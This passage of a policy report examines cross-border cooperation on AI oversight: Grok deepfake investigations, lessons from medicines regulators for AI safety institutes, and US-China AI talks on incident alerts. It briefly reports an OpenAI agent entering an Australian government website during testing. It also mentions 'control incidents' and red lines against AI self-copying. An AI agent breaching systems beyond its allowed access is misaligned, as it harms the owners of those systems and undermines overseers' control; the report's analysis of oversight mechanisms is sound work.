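| Canada | Privacy Commissioner | Widened an investigation of X to cover Grok and xAI | No |
| European Union | European Commission | Ordered X to keep documents, then opened formal proceedings on 26 January | Yes |
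| France | Paris prosecutors | Investigated the images | No |
| India | Information technology ministry | Demanded a report and warned X that it could lose legal protections | No |
| Indonesia | Communications ministry | Blocked Grok temporarily | No |
| Ireland | Data Protection Commission | Opened an investigation | No |
| Malaysia | Communications regulator | Blocked Grok temporarily and announced legal action | No |
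| United Kingdom | Ofcom | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | – |
| United Kingdom | Information Commissioner's Office | Opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February | No |

Lawfare reported that French authorities also searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of an investigation into how the platform handles illegal content. In the United States, California's attorney general promised to use every available tool, but by mid-January no federal regulator had responded officially.

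The authorities applied different laws, which made a common case difficult. Ofcom (2026) explained that it could examine how illegal images spread on X but could not investigate their creation in the separate Grok app. Privacy regulators could ask, for both products, whether xAI had any right to use people's photographs in this way.

The cases also moved at different speeds. Canada's Privacy Commissioner found in June that X and xAI had broken privacy law, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. xAI agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits but refused to suspend its image generator, and the commissioner had no power to force it to. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision by 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The European Commission's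 case was also unresolved in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls the case a critical stress test for the EU's online platform law.

### One joint statement and little visible exchange

There appears to be no public record of a regulator sending confidential evidence about Grok to a regulator in another country, apart from contacts within the EU system. The Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reports that Coimisiún na Meán was in touch with the European Commission, but they were cooperating under a shared EU law. Ofcom wrote in February that it was working closely with the British privacy regulator "and others", whom it did not name.

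Jahangir (2026) asked regulators about their contacts with each other for *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*, but none gave details. An Ofcom spokesperson said cooperation continued but national rules and limits on information sharing affected it. Australia's eSafety Commissioner said it was engaging closely with other regulators. Regulators seldom discuss the evidence in an open case, so they may have exchanged information in confidence, but the public evidence suggests that the countries acted in parallel.

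The clearest joint action was the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), which 61 privacy authorities, including those of Britain, Canada, France, Ireland and Brazil, signed on 23 February. They called for strong safeguards and quick removal of harmful images, and said that they "aim to share information on their approaches" where the law allows. The statement is not binding and does not mention Grok. Information about an approach to enforcement is also much less sensitive than a company's documents.

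The group that coordinated the statement was more optimistic about sharing. In *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026), its co-chairs acknowledge that laws can restrict, for example, the exchange of personal data. But they say that regulators can discuss most of their compliance work "to some level", and that many have explicit legal powers to share information with foreign counterparts.

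Online safety regulators have a similar forum, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network (GOSRN), in which Ofcom, eSafety and Coimisiún na Meán take part. According to the *GOSRN Annual Report 2025* (2026), its members hold quarterly discussions on subjects such as deepfakes and have working groups on supervision and risk assessment. South Korea's regulator once suggested that the forum could lead joint investigations, but members would first need the legal authority to take part.

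Ofcom and the European Commission have not visibly exchanged information about X, although both were investigating whether it had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. The Commission had been on Ofcom's list for two years, and section 114 would have allowed Ofcom to send it the results, so a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain the absence of visible exchange. One possible reason is that each regulator could make X answer its questions directly, so neither depended on the other for evidence.

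Better information sharing might also have done little to make xAI comply. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares the Grok case with that of Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that several countries investigated in parallel. She concludes that regulators can hardly enforce a penalty abroad without help from authorities in the company's home country. The United States has no federal privacy regulator that could give such help against xAI.

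### What AI institutes could copy

The medicines agencies needed a statute that permitted disclosure, a promise of confidentiality, an assessment of each other's competence and a decision to rely on each other's findings. Ofcom's system covers disclosure and confidentiality but does not require Ofcom to accept a partner's conclusions. That may be why ministers' listed criteria for partners included independence and human rights records but not technical skill. AI institutes could also start by sharing confidential information with a partner that can protect it, and decide later whether to rely on its tests.

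A direct copy of the American medicines law would exclude most institutes. The FDA may share secrets from an inspection only with a government that has the authority to obtain them by other means, and most institutes cannot compel a developer to disclose anything. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act creates a similar problem because it allows confidential information to be shared abroad only with regulators. A law for institutes would need a different condition, for example that the developer had already given both institutes access to the same model.

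A bigger difference is that frontier AI developers can refuse to give institutes access to their models and still sell them, whereas a drug company that dislikes the exchange of inspection reports cannot refuse inspections and keep selling its medicines. A law that routinely let institutes share information against developers' wishes might therefore leave the institutes with less to share.

The FDA's exception for dangerous drugs would be easier to adapt. An institute could normally respect the developer's conditions but warn a foreign partner when it had good reason to expect deaths or serious damage. The law would have to define that danger narrowly, because almost any finding about hacking could seem urgent. The law should also limit the warning to what the partner needs for its own defence.

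The confidentiality promises would need fewer changes. An institute could tell its partners how far its own public access laws protect a developer's secrets, promise to report demands from courts or parliament, and pass material only to bodies that have an arrangement with the source. It could also promise not to let a regulator use the material to fine the developer. This last promise would address a worry that hardly arises in medicines, where the agencies on both sides already enforce the law.

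Assessing a partner regulator's competence is harder in AI than in medicines. Medicines inspectors judge a factory against detailed written rules, and the factory may change little from year to year. AI testers have no agreed pass mark, and the International Network's first pilot showed that even a simple test can produce different scores for the same model. AI models can also change faster than factories. Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5 in less than three months, while the FDA needed five years to assess its European partners.

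But the FDA was assessing agencies, whose working habits last longer than any one product. An institute could check whether a partner institute keeps complete records, looks for faults in its tests, protects secrets and resists pressure from developers. The two institutes could test the same open-weight model and examine each other's records. They would need to repeat the assessment more often than medicines agencies do, because a team that was good at marking question sets in 2024 might be poor at testing agents in 2026. They could also recognise one kind of test at a time, much as the EU and the United States began with human medicines and left out vaccines.

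Institutes would be taking a risk if they relied on each other's results the way medicines agencies do. If a competent British team shows that it can defeat a model's safeguards, a Canadian team has little reason to prove it again. If the British team finds no way past them, the Canadians learn much less, because another team might succeed. Either result also applies only to the version tested. Institutes could reasonably accept a partner's finding that a model is dangerous, but they should be slower to accept a finding that it is safe.

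European and American medicines agencies can send their own inspectors if they doubt a result. Most AI institutes have no such option before a model's release, so they would have to rely on a partner's findings and could not check them until the model was in use.

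## Summits, the United Nations and the talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese developers make most of the world's leading AI models, but the two governments' AI specialists have no link like those between medicines inspectors or between the British and American institutes. The governments have dealt with each other on AI mainly through presidents, ministers and diplomats. By early December 2026 these contacts had produced two understandings about military AI and a plan to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither government had announced a joint test of any model.

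### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. The only meeting under Biden took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led a delegation that included the science ministry, the internet regulator and the economic planning agency. Some of these bodies employed people who understood the technology, but diplomats and security officials were in charge. There is no public sign that the US institute, then six months old, took part.

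American and Chinese officials explained how they saw the risks of AI and how they governed it at home. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round of talks.

Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024 by affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, but China had not. The commitment is a single sentence, which each government published in its own account of the meeting. It does not cover AI that detects an incoming attack or advises a commander, although a mistake by such a system could also start a war. The commitment would be very hard to verify, because no outside tester could inspect either country's nuclear command system.

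Little followed for a year and a half. President Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed on a one-year trade truce. They also discussed chips, but Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* (2025) mentions no talks on AI risks.

### The talks of 2026

The subject came up again after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its first aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Both governments could support that without much trust in each other, since neither wants criminals or terrorists to have such a model.

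Bessent ran the talks for the American side, so the officials who negotiate tariffs also handled AI. China's commerce ministry said in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, that the first dialogue took place in New York in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed the system on 20 September and that the two sides left controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had recommended in May that they handle chips separately, to improve the atmosphere. Because chips are excluded, the dialogue cannot settle China's main grievance.

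The presidents agreed to create the channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, six days after Bessent's proposal. The Korea Times relayed the White House's account (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), and China's foreign ministry published its own. The White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it an AI dialogue. Trump told reporters that day that the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

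On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda, saying he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such testing is the everyday work of an AI safety institute, and this seems to be the first time a senior American official in these talks has publicly proposed discussing it with China. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing.

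Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers much more than the nuclear commitment of 2024 but has even less formal backing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains it. The governments also have not explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

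The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, again under the trade mechanism, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Teams from both sides had prepared the agenda and the list of participants over several rounds of online and in-person talks, so specialists may have been involved. But the public accounts name only Bessent, He and the presidents, and none mentions the US institute or a Chinese testing body.

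The talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* doubt that Trump can still deliver everything he promised, and say Beijing sees him as a check on harder-line Americans. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

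### What an incident channel would need

In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would call for a warning and what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. LaRoche takes the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as his model.

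The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a government usually knows when its own army has launched a missile. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital network during a test, the company would probably find out first and would have to tell Washington before Washington could warn Beijing. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June, but the company did not inform Australia until September. The speed of a hotline between capitals therefore depends on the reporting rules inside each country, and in December American developers still had no clear statutory duty to report such incidents.

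Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the message, because a state that had hacked the hospital on purpose could also blame a runaway agent. Technical agencies could help by agreeing in advance which records should accompany a warning, such as the agent's instructions and a log of its actions. They could also agree on a threshold for sending one. The definition of a "control incident" that CAISSI and two security agencies published in October could serve as a first draft, though China would presumably want one it had helped to write.

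Each warning would also reveal something about what the sender's models can do and how badly its companies control them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials see this as a benefit, because they believe safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. But China can learn the same things about the United States, so each side has a reason to report as little as possible.

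### Why the institutes have no link

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but not the Seoul agreement that led to the Network, and it is still not a member. China is unlikely to be invited now because the United States is a member, and NIST describes countering authoritarian influence as one of its aims in the Network.

China has no single body that matches the British or American institute. In Paris in February 2025, Chinese researchers presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The association is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. It represents Chinese AI safety researchers internationally, while its members do most of the research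 and testing.

The power to compel companies belongs to another body, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This internet regulator requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. The assessments mostly cover political and other forbidden content, so they are of little use to a foreign team studying biological weapons or loss of control. An American official might contact the association or CAICT to compare test methods, but would need the regulator to discuss legal duties and a more senior official to approve the exchange. This arrangement is unfamiliar to foreigners, but it cannot be the main obstacle, because France also built its institute from existing organisations and still takes part in the Network.

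The American restrictions are harder to get around. The United States and China renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, but they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. Export controls can also cover technical conversations with foreigners, and contact with Chinese specialists would attract especially close attention. The US institute has tested several Chinese models, but without a Chinese partner and under its mandate to examine adversaries' systems.

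Politics has made this worse even as the presidents have become friendlier. In mid-November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. On 1 December China's commerce ministry protested against these rules and US sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. An American tester would have needed very firm political support to share a method with Chinese colleagues that week.

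Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has said that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Open-weight models would be a natural place to start, because testers in both countries can already download the same Chinese models. They could agree on a set of tasks, run them separately and compare the scores. The United States would not have to give China access to any American system, and the exercise would show whether each side's results could be trusted. Both governments would still have to approve the exercise.

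### Unofficial meetings of scientists

Scientists have partly filled the gap. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Another group, including researchers from the United States and China, agreed on research priorities in Singapore in April 2025.

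The newest product of such contacts is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with Chinese government support. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work from Beijing and Cambridge. They used 22 indicators to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most countries had set up institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They found particularly clear gaps in exchanging risk information across borders and in joint exercises.

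The contributors include the leading Chinese AI companies Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, as well as the British Standards Institution and the French non-profit SaferAI. The study lists no American frontier developer and no institute from the Network. It also leaves out military uses of AI. It was therefore easier to agree on than an official text would have been.

Unofficial meetings let participants try out an idea without committing a government. Chinese officials may accept a foreign proposal more readily if they hear from their own scientists that it makes sense. The red lines on weapons and self-copying resemble subjects that institutes now test, but influence is hard to prove because governments and scientists were reading the same research. Scientists cannot exchange secret test results or promise that their country will follow a recommendation. *Experts chart practical ways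 for AI dialogue* (2026), in China's state-owned China Daily, covered an October discussion at Brookings about the official dialogue that such meetings cannot replace.

### Summits and the United Nations

The large international meetings have the advantage of including China, and their results are mostly general statements.

| Meeting | Main output | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI; plan for a shared scientific report | Signed | Signed |
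| Seoul, May 2024 | Agreement to link institutes; safety promises from 16 companies, one of them Chinese | Signed | Did not sign the government statements |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; a foundation for public-interest AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration; company promises on testing in more languages | Endorsed | Endorsed |

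The United States and China have been most willing to sign the same text when it commits them to little. The Seoul summit did the most for the AI safety institutes, but China did not join the agreement to link them.

The International AI Safety Report is probably the most useful result of the summits for specialists. Bengio's team of about 100 experts published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of the advisory panel for the first edition. The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps experts from rival countries work on the same text. But the experts rely mainly on published research, so they see the institutes' confidential findings only if somebody releases them.

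The United Nations has set up a similar process for all its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research without telling governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. The assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Two years earlier, the United States and China had each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI.

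In September 2026 a smaller group of governments tried to move faster. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of "like-minded ministers" on 18 September to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. Three days later, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which its supporters launched at the General Assembly. The Cabinet Office mentions both in its announcement of the partnership with Canada, but lists no new duties or institutions resulting from them.

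British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "single set of global principles and standards" the same week, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. Trump repeated this position in Shenzhen in November, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American government was thus willing to discuss incidents with its main rival while opposing common rules with its allies. A bilateral channel lets Washington decide what it shares, which a global standard might not allow.

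### The theory of direct ties between agencies

Political scientists were studying direct contact between government agencies long before AI safety institutes existed. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (1974), used the term "transgovernmental relations" for direct dealings between parts of different governments without close control by their leaders. Officials who meet regularly may begin by coordinating routine work and over time form a coalition, in which an agency works with its foreign counterpart to win an argument against other parts of its own government.

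A head of government might reasonably worry about such coalitions. If CAISSI's specialists thought British testers should get a model early, they and the British could press the White House together. Moving CAISSI's leaders closer to the White House makes that less likely. The institute's foreign contacts also now fit Keohane and Nye's definition less well than in 2024, because the move puts them under the supervision of the president's staff.

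Anne-Marie Slaughter argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that states increasingly act abroad through their separate parts, with regulators, judges and legislators each dealing with their foreign counterparts. Regulators exchange information, help each other enforce the law and gradually bring their rules into line. Slaughter saw these networks as a way to manage global problems without a world government.

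The main arguments for the networks are speed, expertise and trust. Two agencies can start work without waiting for a legislature to ratify a treaty, and can change a method when the technology changes. The officials involved understand the subject. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so an official who leaks a secret or hides a mistake will find it harder to get help next time. The British and American institutes fit this description well and kept working together through a trade dispute.

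The usual objection is that nobody elected these officials. If specialists agree on a method abroad and bring it home as settled practice, parliament and the public may never discuss the choices behind it. Outsiders may also see little of what was agreed. The text of the 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States, for example, appears to be unpublished. To address this problem, Slaughter proposed making networks more visible and connecting legislators across borders so that they could supervise the networks. Her remedy would work for memoranda and test methods, which governments could publish at little risk, but less well for the results of tests on unreleased models, where secrecy protects the public as well as the company.

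Networks also leave countries out. Agencies prefer partners that have skilled staff and can keep information confidential, so rich countries tend to write the methods that others later adopt. Slaughter wanted all affected governments to have a chance to join the discussion. The Network has only one African member, Kenya, and neither India nor China belongs. A small membership made sense at first, because even three institutes had trouble agreeing on a score for a school mathematics test. It becomes harder to defend when the group writes guidance that it hopes the rest of the world will use but excludes China, which makes most of the leading open-weight models.

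### The two channels compared

The technical channel is usually more detailed, and the diplomatic channel includes more countries. On the other points, the two differ less than the theory suggests.

| | Technical channel | Diplomatic channel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A week for the British and American assessment of Kimi K3; 20 months for the Network's first guidance | 28 months between the first US–China talks on AI and the next; six days from the alert proposal to an agreement |
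| Detail | Code, test records and scores | One sentence on nuclear weapons; nothing in writing on other military decisions |
| Secrecy | Protects companies' secrets and dangerous findings | Protects negotiating positions; each side publishes its own account |
| Binding force | None in the agreements between institutes | None so far, though governments can conclude treaties |
| Membership | Ten members in the Network, without China | Two countries in the US–China talks; almost all at the UN |
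| Who can break it off | The institutes, their governments or a developer | Either government |

How fast a channel works seems to depend mostly on how many people must consent and how much they want the outcome. Diplomats acted quickly when two presidents wanted a result before the end of a visit, while specialists took longer when ten members had to agree on every sentence. But a quick political agreement can leave details unsettled. The presidents took less than a week to agree that the alert channel would exist, and left its staffing and threshold for later, whereas two teams of testers could hardly have begun without agreeing on what to count.

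Keeping technical information secret may prevent another country from fixing a dangerous weakness, while secrecy in diplomacy may leave the public unsure what its government has promised. The understanding in Shenzhen, for example, is known mainly from Bessent's interview.

Politicians can interrupt both channels, but developers can interrupt only the technical one. In September 2026 a White House request held up British testing of new models because the companies complied. No company could have stopped Bessent from meeting He, but the US–China dialogue shares a timetable and negotiators with the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could end it even if both sides still wanted to discuss AI.

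### Whether technical ties come first

One view is that technical ties help governments prepare for political agreements, as they did in arms control. In 1976, scientific experts from both sides of the Cold War began working together on how to detect nuclear tests. Over the next two decades, the group ran large trials in which countries exchanged seismic data. When governments negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s, they already knew a good deal about how to detect violations. On this view, American and Chinese testers should start comparing methods now, so that their leaders have something workable to sign if they ever want a stronger agreement. The unsettled details of the incident channel support this argument.

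The opposing view is that technical ties last only as long as politicians allow them. American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories worked together closely on the security of nuclear materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. The scientists became friends and secured a lot of dangerous material, but Russia ended most of the work after relations broke down over Ukraine in 2014. The Geneva talks on AI led to no contact between testers because neither government followed up, and a technical exchange became a serious possibility only when Trump and Xi agreed to talk. The seismologists also had their governments' approval from the start.

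The evidence on the United States and China better supports the second view of how contact begins. Scientists had been meeting unofficially since 2023, but their meetings did not produce a link between official testers. The first view is more convincing about what should happen once leaders have given permission. A promise to warn the other side of serious incidents will be of little use if the officials on duty disagree about what an incident is, and presidents will not write that definition themselves. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices would give the two governments a reason to bring in people who could write it, if the dialogue lasts long enough for the exchange to begin.
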